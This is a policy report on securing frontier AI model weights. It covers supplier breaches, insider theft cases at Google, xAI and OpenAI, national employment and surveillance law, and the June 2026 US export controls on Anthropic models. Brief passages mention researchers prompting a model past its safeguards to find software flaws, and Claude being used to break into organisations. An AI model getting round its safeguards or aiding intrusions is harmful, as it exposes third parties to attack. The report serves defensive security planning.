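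Companies were also slow to remove access. The contractors' route to Anthropic's models stayed open for weeks, and the Microsoft signing key that hackers used in 2023 dated from 2016. A developer can make a supplier's access expire when a task ends, so that nobody has to remember to remove it. This wouldn't have stopped the forum group on the first day, but it might have stopped anyone from using an old account to open a new model.

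The hardest suppliers to secure are those that a developer's own suppliers rely on. Anthropic had a relationship with Mercor, which used LiteLLM, whose maintainers used Trivy. LiteLLM and Trivy are the kind of "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers" that the SL5 draft tells developers to look for. Flow-down clauses could oblige Mercor to check the software it uses, but volunteers and companies that give software away usually have no contract to which such a clause could be added. The developer would therefore have to require its suppliers to test free software before installing it, or to run it where it can't reach anything sensitive.

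Competing developers also share suppliers. The compromise of one labelling firm worried Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and one testing company's mistake affected several of its customers. If each developer sends a shared supplier its own security rules, the supplier has to reconcile them, and misunderstandings like the one at Irregular become more likely. A single set of rules would be easier to follow, but a mistake in it would affect every developer that relied on it.

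### Has anyone stolen weights through a supplier?

There is no public case of a frontier model's weights being stolen through a supplier. The nearest examples are the two leaks that RAND cited, both of which came through outsiders who had been given the weights. Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and a copy was on a public forum within about a week. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked the company's model in 2024. These outsiders were not suppliers, but a host or a customer with its own data centre is in a similar position.

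The absence of a public case is fairly good evidence that no amateur has stolen a recent frontier model and posted it online, because people would notice. It is much weaker evidence against theft by a state or a corporate spy, who would want to keep it secret. The known supplier cases are biased for the same reason, since they leave out thefts that stayed secret. Coinbase's attackers and the people who took Mercor's data wanted money and had to make themselves known, and the forum group's case came out because somebody in or near the group talked to a reporter.

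The victim may not know about a breach either. The organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed even a fairly crude attack, and Anthropic's first search of its own records missed an incident. A host that discovered a theft might hesitate to tell the developer, and California's law might not require the developer to report it.

If three thefts of weights had occurred, and each had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, the chance that the public had heard of none would be about 51 percent. Nobody knows the true chance that a theft becomes public, but it is probably lower for thefts by a state's intelligence service than for thefts by a criminal gang.

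## Can staff in every country be vetted and monitored alike?

An employee can do the same damage as a bribed contractor and often has more access. Three alleged insider cases at American AI companies have become public since early 2024, though none is publicly reported to have involved the theft of weights. All three happened in the San Francisco Bay Area, close to the companies' security teams, so the risk isn't confined to distant offices.

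### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs AI jobs in its data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's TPU chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Google rents such machines to other developers, so Ding worked for a cloud provider as well as an AI developer.

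Google had a system that logged transfers out of its network. Ding got around it by copying text into the notes program on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. Google noticed only in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

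Google's security staff then received a tip about Ding's activities in Beijing, according to The Wire China. He had presented himself to investors there as the head of his own AI company. Google searched its older records only after this tip, and found the first 500 files. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance while Ding was in China.

Google had no control to ensure follow-up. It had the records on the day its investigator spoke to Ding, but it accepted his signed statement and did not check the records for another three weeks. Its system for comparing badge use with login locations also had a weakness, because someone else can scan an employee's badge.

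In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

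On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years, but Ding received less than one, so a developer can't rely on the likely sentence to deter the next person.

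### Xuechen Li at xAI

Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and helped to train its Grok models, which gave him access to components across the company's technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of copying trade secrets on 25 July 2025 from his work laptop to storage he controlled. That day, he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He had accepted a job at OpenAI when he resigned three days later. According to xAI, he renamed and compressed the files and deleted logs, then admitted the copying in a handwritten document with his lawyer present.

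xAI found the copying on 11 August during a routine review of security logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. That was 17 days after the copying and ten days after Li's last day at work. xAI lists background checks, security training, encrypted laptops and a NIST standard among its protections. These are sensible, but none of them stops an employee with proper access from uploading a file to a private account. The missing control was a block on such uploads, or at least an alarm that went off the same day.

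In September 2025, a federal judge temporarily barred Li from generative-AI work at competitors. xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of encouraging former xAI staff to bring secrets with them. The judge dismissed that suit for the second time in June 2026, without allowing xAI to amend it, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She held that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

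### The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, over the device. They say cameras showed him near the room several times, although he was not authorised to enter it (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*, 2026). He allegedly went in on 5 October and looked behind the television. Security staff opened a bag he had left elsewhere that day and found his wallet and a similar device.

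Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Officials believe he wanted to capture discussions of OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). In a motion for his release, his lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that nobody should presume the investigation was complete.

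The judge first held him without bail as a flight risk (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). On 24 November, the judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). By 3 December, prosecutors were asking for the bond to be revoked (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026). No court has decided whether he did it.

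If the allegations are true, the room lacked a door that opened only for people with permission to use it. But OpenAI found the recorder within about two days, much faster than Google's year and a half. Any office in any country can also search its rooms regularly. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, report that researchers called more broadly for tighter limits on employees' access to sensitive information.

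Stricter hiring checks would probably not have stopped Ding or Li. Ding had been at Google for three years before he began copying files, and xAI already checked the backgrounds of people who might see its data. The measures a company is allowed to take after hiring someone matter more, and national laws differ most on these.

### Applicants under false identities

Hiring checks matter more when applicants use false identities. Constantin reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus, expects more such applicants and also warns that states and competitors could pressure staff after they join. The prospectus doesn't say whether anyone with a false identity was hired.

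In 2024, the security-training company KnowBe4 reported that it had unknowingly hired a North Korean as a software engineer for its internal AI team. He used a stolen American identity and an altered photograph, and passed four video interviews and a background check. The check found nothing because the identity belonged to a real person with a clean record. KnowBe4 caught him when his new laptop began loading malicious software.

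A background check searches the records under a name, so someone still has to confirm that the name belongs to the applicant, for instance by meeting them in person, checking their original documents and handing over the laptop at the same time. A developer can do this as easily in Bengaluru as in San Francisco, which makes it one of the few parts of vetting where identical controls are realistic. For remote staff, it costs little more than a plane ticket.

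### What developers do now

Large developers already combine several measures against insiders, according to Constantin, who draws on the *Financial Times*. OpenAI has put turnstiles in its offices and set different access rules for private and public meeting rooms. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building used by its Superintelligence Lab. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors for insider risk.

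Anthropic and OpenAI have recruited from US intelligence agencies. Anthropic's recruits include people in "internal risk" roles who watch its staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency.

These recruits know how foreign intelligence services approach people, which few software companies do. But their experience and contacts are mostly American. A former FBI agent investigating an engineer in Munich has no special powers there, and may be used to methods that German law doesn't allow.

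### What the law allows in five countries

Anthropic has offices in all five countries below. The table covers the rules for ordinary private employers and omits the special rules for defence work or classified information.

| Country | Checks on applicants | Monitoring of staff | Staff's collective say | Selection by nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Written consent for agency reports (Fair Credit Reporting Act); in California, criminal records only after a conditional offer (Fair Chance Act) | Broadly allowed on work systems; New York requires written notice | No works councils | No preference for citizens over refugees or most permanent residents, unless a law or government contract requires it (Immigration and Nationality Act) |
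| United Kingdom | For most jobs, only unspent convictions (Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974) | Must be necessary and proportionate, and normally open (UK GDPR) | Consultation if enough staff request it, but no veto | Counts as race discrimination, with narrow exceptions that include national security (Equality Act 2010) |
| Germany | Only questions relevant to the job; strict limits on criminal data (GDPR, Article 10) | Secret monitoring needs concrete suspicion | A works council must agree to monitoring technology (Works Constitution Act, section 87) | EU citizens have equal rights to jobs; exclusion of others can be indirect ethnic discrimination |
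| India | Few statutory limits | Data law makes room for preventing corporate espionage (Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023) | Advisory committees in some large workplaces | No general ban for private employers |
| Japan | Consent needed for criminal-record data (Act on the Protection of Personal Information) | Allowed for a stated purpose under internal rules | Employer must hear a staff representative on work rules, but there is no veto | Unequal treatment after hiring is unlawful (Labour Standards Act, Article 3), but the article doesn't cover hiring |

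RAND's SL3 calls for extensive screening every six months for people near the weights. A developer could ask its American staff to agree to this as a condition of their jobs. In Germany, it would have to show why each question was relevant to the job, and employees' consent wouldn't help much because data regulators doubt that they can freely refuse an employer. Japanese police don't normally issue criminal-record certificates for domestic hiring, so an office in Tokyo may have to rely on what the applicant says and on private checks.

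The EU's Code of Practice calls for background checks on anyone who could access unreleased weights, but the GDPR allows the use of criminal-record data only under official control or where a specific law permits it. A developer in Munich can reduce the problem by checking identity, education and past employment more thoroughly. Under the Code, it can use a different measure if that measure achieves the same objective, but someone still has to judge whether a check such as calling a former employer does so.

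RAND's SL4 goes further and includes a programme like the one for US nuclear weapons staff. In the US, the UK, Germany and Japan, government clearance is generally tied to government secrets or other officially protected work, so a company can't simply buy it for engineers who handle only its own secrets. Japan widened its system in 2025 to cover economic-security information, but the government has to designate the information first.

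India and Germany differ especially sharply on monitoring. India's data-protection act of 2023 lists "prevention of corporate espionage" among the purposes for which an employer may use staff data without consent. The act's main provisions were due to take effect 18 months after the government published its rules in November 2025. In Germany, the Federal Labour Court ruled in 2017 that an employer couldn't use evidence from a program that secretly recorded everything an employee typed. The employer had no concrete suspicion of the employee when it installed the program, and it lost the case over his dismissal.

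German works councils have the strongest position of any staff body in the five countries. Employees can elect one in a workplace with at least five permanent staff. The council has to agree before the employer introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. The courts read this rule broadly, so even a log of who opened the weights file could need the council's agreement. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The council can therefore delay and shape the monitoring, but it would rarely be able to block a reasonable log.

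British law falls between these two. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, told employers in 2023 guidance to assess high-risk monitoring before starting it and to monitor covertly only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime. A London office could therefore use much the same automatic alarms as one in San Francisco, as long as staff know about them.

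Selecting staff by nationality is legally risky in several of these countries, even when a developer thinks it would improve security. In 2023, the US Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and people granted asylum. SpaceX had cited export rules, but those rules treat both groups like citizens. The department dropped the case in 2025. A developer faces less legal risk when a law requires it to exclude people, as deemed-export rules can and as the ban on foreign nationals' access did in June 2026.

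A developer can avoid some of these differences by monitoring access to the weights instead of monitoring staff. It can block large transfers, require two approvals and record every time someone opens the file, without reading anyone's messages. German staff would still have a say in how the developer uses the records. But this monitoring is much easier to justify in all five countries than a program that watches everything an engineer does, and it would probably have been more useful against Li.

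### Does compliance depend on culture?

There is little good evidence from within a single company on whether staff in certain countries take rules less seriously, as security managers sometimes assume. There is none from the offices of a frontier developer. Most research asks people what they would do, which is a poor guide to what they do when a deadline is close.

Rocha Flores, Holm and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating personal determinants of phishing and the effect of national culture*, sent a survey to 2,099 employees of nine organisations in Sweden, the US and India, then sent the same people fake phishing messages without warning. Training, computer experience and general security awareness were all associated with better resistance to phishing. The researchers compared 15 links between such factors and people's behaviour across the three countries, and found that six differed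 in strength.

So the same training may not work equally well everywhere. The result doesn't show that any of the three nationalities is more careless, and with only nine organisations it's hard to separate the effect of the country from that of the employer. *Applying an extended model of deterrence across cultures* (Hovav and D'Arcy, 2012) similarly found that the deterrent effect of some security measures differed between American and South Korean computer users, though its survey measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

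A study of parking tickets gives a better idea of how much enforcement matters. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) studied United Nations diplomats from about 150 countries, who were all subject to the same parking rules in New York. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity meant the city couldn't make them pay. The worst mission ran up about 250 unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, while several had none. Diplomats from more corrupt countries generally had more. After the city gained the power to take away their number plates, unpaid tickets fell by almost 98 percent.

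Diplomats' parking is an imperfect guide to how engineers treat information security. Still, the differences between countries were widest when breaking the rule carried no penalty, and the drop in violations is so large that it would be odd for a developer to worry much about national character before it had made its rules hard to break.

Extra training, a common response to poor results at a site, may not achieve much. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on an eight-month test of more than 19,500 employees at one American hospital system. The trained staff's failure rate on the phishing tests was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained staff's. A hardware security key protects careless and careful employees about equally well, because it won't work on a fake login page.

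A developer could compare its own offices by sending each the same test messages, but many of the offices are small, so the results would need careful interpretation. In an office of 50 people, the difference between a 5 percent and a 10 percent failure rate is only two or three people, which is too few to rule out chance from a single test.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

ProPublica reported in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (2025) that Microsoft had for almost a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. Department rules kept foreign workers away from sensitive data, so the engineers worked through "digital escorts", who were Americans with security clearances. An engineer described what needed doing, and the escort, who had permission to access the system but not the skill to maintain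 it, typed or pasted in the commands.

Many of the escorts knew much less about the software than the engineers they supervised. Some were former soldiers with little programming experience who earned not much more than the minimum wage. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica.

Microsoft replied that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data, that it trained the escorts, and that it had other checks on their work. ProPublica didn't report that any engineer had abused the arrangement, but within days of the article Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers to support the Defense Department's cloud. The department ordered a review and later demanded an outside audit.

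Microsoft had formally applied the same rule to everyone with direct access to the system, since each had a clearance, but the people who decided what they typed were in another country, outside the clearance system. A frontier developer could easily repeat this mistake. If it lets only vetted staff in California log into the machines that hold the weights, its engineers in London or Zurich will still have to fix faults at night, so they'll send commands to a colleague who is allowed to run them. That colleague is a safeguard only if they understand the commands and have time to refuse.

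The escorts that the SL5 draft requires for vendors could have the same problem, because someone can pass vetting without understanding what a hardware technician is doing inside a server. Competent escorts would have to be engineers, who are expensive to employ just to watch someone else work, which is presumably why Microsoft used low-paid escorts.

### What suspicion costs

Vetting and monitoring fall hardest on foreign-born staff, and frontier developers employ many of them. MacroPolo, a research group that studied the Chinese economy, estimated in 2023 that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the US. Treating all such researchers as suspects would cover a large part of a developer's research team.

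Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, of whom two are spies and 1,500 were born abroad. Its monitoring wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent staff born in the country. It also gives weight to foreign travel and foreign relatives, so it wrongly flags 3 percent of those born abroad. The system would raise about 80 false alarms. About 45 of these, or 56 percent, would be about foreign-born employees, who are 30 percent of the staff. Even if the system caught both spies, about 80 of the 82 people flagged would be innocent.

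American universities went through something similar from 2018 to 2022, when the Justice Department's China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, investigated many academics of Chinese origin. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities. About 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer, and those who thought about leaving may not have left. But a developer would be worse off if even a few of its best people left for a competitor, because they would take their knowledge of its methods with them.

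The Ding case also supports some caution about judging risk by nationality. Ding worked for Chinese companies while Google employed him, and he took Google's secrets, but the judge found no indication at trial that his colleagues in China had ties to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). His undisclosed second job was a much better warning sign than his nationality, and an employer can ask about second jobs in every country where it has an office.

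Strict rules on information can also catch people they were never meant for. On 9 October 2026, the day of Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

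The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can break a real rule while doing useful work. Either way, colleagues who think talking to an evaluator could get them fired will talk less, and they may also hesitate to report a weakness in company security. Google learned about Ding's company from a tip, so a developer that frightens its staff may lose one of its better ways to catch a thief.

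Whistleblower laws protect staff unevenly. California's SB 53 covers certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to the right people inside the company, but it doesn't list private evaluators such as METR as recipients. The UK and the EU have different rules on whom an employee may tell. A developer could avoid much of the confusion by writing down what its staff may share with each evaluator and giving every office the same list.

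## How do national laws make sites unequal?

A developer can write the same security rules for San Francisco, London and Abu Dhabi, but must obey different laws in each. A law may forbid the developer from giving certain people access to a model, let officials demand access, or set conditions for the building where the model runs. In June 2026, the United States barred many Anthropic employees from the company's newest models, with immediate effect.

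### Eighteen days in June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws despite its safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. According to Axios' *Scoop*, officials tried unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pause the release.

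That Friday, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as an order to cut off access for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including those on the company's own staff. Anthropic would need a licence to give any of them access. According to Cyber Security News, a trade publication, a licence was also needed to send the model out of the United States, move it from one foreign country to another, or pass it on within a foreign country.

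*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but its older models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional hearing in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter (S&P Global, 2026).

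On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter offered no such exemption for Fable 5. For four days, then, a British engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

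The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

### How showing someone a file becomes an export

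The order could reach employees in California because US law treats some disclosures inside the country as exports. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law considers this an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. An engineer born in India who later became British counts as British. US citizens, US permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum don't count as foreign. A company might need a licence to share the same technology with about half the staff in one room, even if it trusts them all equally.

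A similar rule applies abroad. If someone in a London office shows a Chinese colleague controlled technology that the office received lawfully, the law may treat this as a "deemed reexport" to China. A developer therefore can't assume that one licence for a foreign office covers everyone who works there.

Whether these rules apply to an AI model depends on what the foreign person receives. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that somebody who sends a prompt and reads the answer receives no technology, because they never see the weights, the architecture or the source code. Access to the weights themselves is probably a release. The essay concedes that the government could point to distillation, in which an imitator trains a new model on the answers. But ordinary software raises a similar problem, because an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version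 a computer runs, and the deemed-export rule still excludes that version.

The government's record also supports the narrower reading. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which there would have been little need for if existing law already covered it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The controls ended a week later, which may have left the court little to decide.

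The two sides in the argument about chat access come closest to agreeing about export controls on the weights themselves, and that point matters more for weight security than chat access does. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. A control limited to the weights would not affect ordinary users, who never receive the file. But it would bar a developer's foreign employees from accessing the weights, and those employees might include people the developer needs to fix whatever worried the government.

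### The control on weights that nobody enforced

The United States had a specific control on weights for a while. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule mainly concerned chips, but it also put the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, on the list of controlled technology under the code 4E091. It left out models whose weights anyone can download. It also warned cloud companies to be careful about helping to train models above the threshold for companies based in certain countries.

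The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. Many people had taken the announcement to mean that the rule was gone, but a control designed for model weights was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. He relied instead on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about foreign military intelligence.

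The bureau formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. The replacement rule removed the entry for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No published rule now specifically controls frontier weights. A developer still has to consider the general rules on technology, especially where a foreign military or intelligence service might be the user. The department can also still send another company a letter like the one Anthropic received. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

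A presidential order of 2 June set up a voluntary alternative, under which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree on partners for early access. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the government still hadn't published its framework for releases by mid-October. A security team planning access for its foreign offices therefore has to allow for rules that haven't been published yet.

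### A foreign office and a mixed team

Under the June letter, making the model available to anyone in London, even an American, needed a licence because London is outside the United States. In San Francisco, whether a licence was needed depended on each employee's status. If a similar order came during a launch and covered the model being trained, Anthropic's on-call engineers in London couldn't legally help with a fault, however good the office's security was.

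A foreign office can prepare for a ban on foreign access by making sure that it isn't the only team able to do an essential job, including security work. If everyone who watches the night-time alarms is in Dublin or Sydney, a ban could leave the weights less protected than before.

A developer with a mixed team in California needs a way to switch off one person's access to one model without disturbing everyone else's. It would also need an accurate record of each employee's status under export law, which it should keep apart from hiring decisions because of discrimination laws. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that contractors and affiliates can also reach a controlled model indirectly, through internal tools and automated workflows. If an American engineer used the model to run an AI agent that answers questions from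 colleagues in Zurich, blocking the colleagues' own logins wouldn't keep them from using it.

Companies that make aircraft and chips have managed similar problems for decades with technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that frontier developers adopt them. For most foreign employees, developers would only check their status and search sanctions lists. Employees who query unreleased models would also be asked about regular travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries. The strictest vetting would apply to the few who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. Since a model can produce controlled information on request, developers would also log employees' prompts and the model's outputs.

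This is a better way to divide people than nationality alone, and it fits an equal-strength standard because the checks increase with the damage a person could do. But the law doesn't let a developer follow it fully. Exceptions let the developer release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but Just Security finds none comparable for Chinese nationals. The developer has to apply for a licence for each of them and keep them away from the controlled work while it waits. The government's policy is to refuse these licences for technical data about weapons. Just Security suggests keeping some employees out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, which is a much narrower restriction than keeping them away from the model.

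The number of people affected could be large. Just Security cites a 2023 estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, though many will since have become citizens or permanent residents. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, thought the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home. The controls lasted only 18 days, so they are weak evidence of whether such rules drive researchers away. Researchers deciding where to work may still remember that the company couldn't promise access to its own models.

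### Can a government demand the weights?

Other laws do the opposite by letting a government require a company to open its systems. None of the four below mentions model weights. Lawmakers wrote them mostly with messages, phone calls and customer files in mind, so the table's answers are interpretations of the wording, not settled law.

| Law | Who approves a demand | Could it reach weights held locally? | Could it reach keys? | Can the company tell anyone? |
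|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | A minister, then a judicial commissioner | Possibly, with a further warrant | It can require the company to remove encryption that it applied | Not without the minister's permission |
| China: National Intelligence Law 2017 | The intelligence agencies; the law doesn't require a court | Yes, under a general duty to assist | Yes, under the same duty | No, it must keep secret what it learns of intelligence work |
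| US: CLOUD Act 2018 | A judge, for the contents of files | Probably, if a cloud company controls the copy, in any country | The Act adds no duty to decrypt | Yes, unless a court orders silence |
| India: Information Technology Act 2000, section 69 | A senior home-affairs official, with a committee reviewing afterwards | Yes, since it covers any information stored on a computer | Yes, if the company controls the key | Not in general, because the rules require confidentiality |

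A British technical capability notice obliges a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to comply with later warrants, but doesn't itself require the operator to hand over data. The Act defines such operators broadly enough to include many online services. Most of the warrants concern communications, so customers' conversations with Claude are a more natural target than its weights. But a warrant for interfering with equipment can authorise the authorities to obtain "any other information" from a computer, which could include weights. A notice can also require a foreign company to act outside Britain, so keeping the key in California wouldn't by itself put the weights beyond a notice's reach.

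India's law is the one that most clearly covers weights. Section 69 applies to "any information generated, transmitted, received or stored in any computer resource" on grounds such as national security, public order or the investigation of an offence. Whoever is in charge of the computer must provide access, and can be imprisoned for up to seven years for refusing. The rules limit decryption demands to information the company encrypted or has the key for. It would help Anthropic a great deal if nobody in its Bengaluru office could release a key.

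The Chinese law is broad but probably matters least for stored copies, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in mainland China and have no obvious reason to keep weights there. It matters more for people and suppliers, because it requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and doesn't say whether this duty ends at the border. Chinese officials have denied that it requires companies to break other countries' laws, but a company that received a request would find it hard to rely on that denial. The Chinese authorities could easily reach the engineers in China whom Microsoft used to maintain US Defense Department systems, even though the computers were in America.

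The CLOUD Act applies to data that an American communications or cloud provider controls, wherever the provider stores it. An American developer can't put its weights beyond the reach of US courts by moving them to Ireland. The Act may matter more to a European developer that rents space from Amazon or Microsoft in its own country, since a US warrant to the host could cover the developer's files. Encrypting the files helps if the host doesn't hold the key.

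### What governments have actually done

In the best-documented British case, the Home Office reportedly gave Apple a notice in January 2025 that would have required access to the encrypted backups of users around the world. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers the following month, but was not allowed to confirm the notice. In April, a tribunal rejected the government's attempt to keep even the bare details of the case secret. In August, the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, though later press reports described a new notice limited to British users.

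The American law, the CLOUD Act, grew out of a warrant that US investigators obtained in 2013 for emails Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft fought the warrant up to the Supreme Court, but Congress passed the act before the court could decide. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that the company couldn't guarantee it would never give US authorities French data without French approval, but said this had not happened.

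India named ten agencies in 2018 that could use section 69. Much less public evidence exists about the Chinese law, because it requires secrecy and companies in China have little opportunity to contest a demand in public.

No government is publicly known to have used any of these laws to obtain a frontier model's weights. Three of the four laws make such a case hard to discover, so this is only modest reassurance. The British and American cases show that governments will ask large companies for data held in other countries, and that a wealthy company can resist for years if it knows about the demand.

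A developer may not know that a government has demanded access from its cloud host. If British officials serve a notice on the host, the host can't tell the developer without permission. A contract that requires the host to report demands for access will normally exempt those that the law makes secret, which are the ones the developer would most want to hear about.

A law that restricts sharing a model can also conflict with one that compels it. Suppose the United States again required a licence to give a model to any foreign person, and a British warrant then required Anthropic's London office to give officials a copy. Handing it over without a licence would break American law, but refusing would break British law. The developer could quickly apply for a licence, but explaining why it needed one might break the British secrecy rule. The developer is in a comfortable position only if the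 London office has no copy and cannot obtain one.

### Data centres in the Gulf

The largest AI site planned outside the United States is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the American and Emirati governments announced in May 2025. G42, an Emirati technology company, is building it. One part, Stargate UAE, is meant to reach 1 gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate that part. Saudi Arabia has similar plans through Humain, a state-backed company.

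G42, which owns the Abu Dhabi site but does not operate it, is close to the state. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. For a developer worried about compelled access, this matters more than the wording of any Emirati statute, because a government with this much influence over the company that controls the building has less need to make a formal demand.

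The Commerce Department said in its account of the 2025 deal that American companies would run the data centres. The Emirates promised to align its rules with American ones to stop chips reaching other countries. In November 2025, the department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. It didn't publish the requirements in full. The published parts mostly cover who gets the chips and who uses them, so outsiders can't tell whether the terms would keep the landlord's staff away from a running model.

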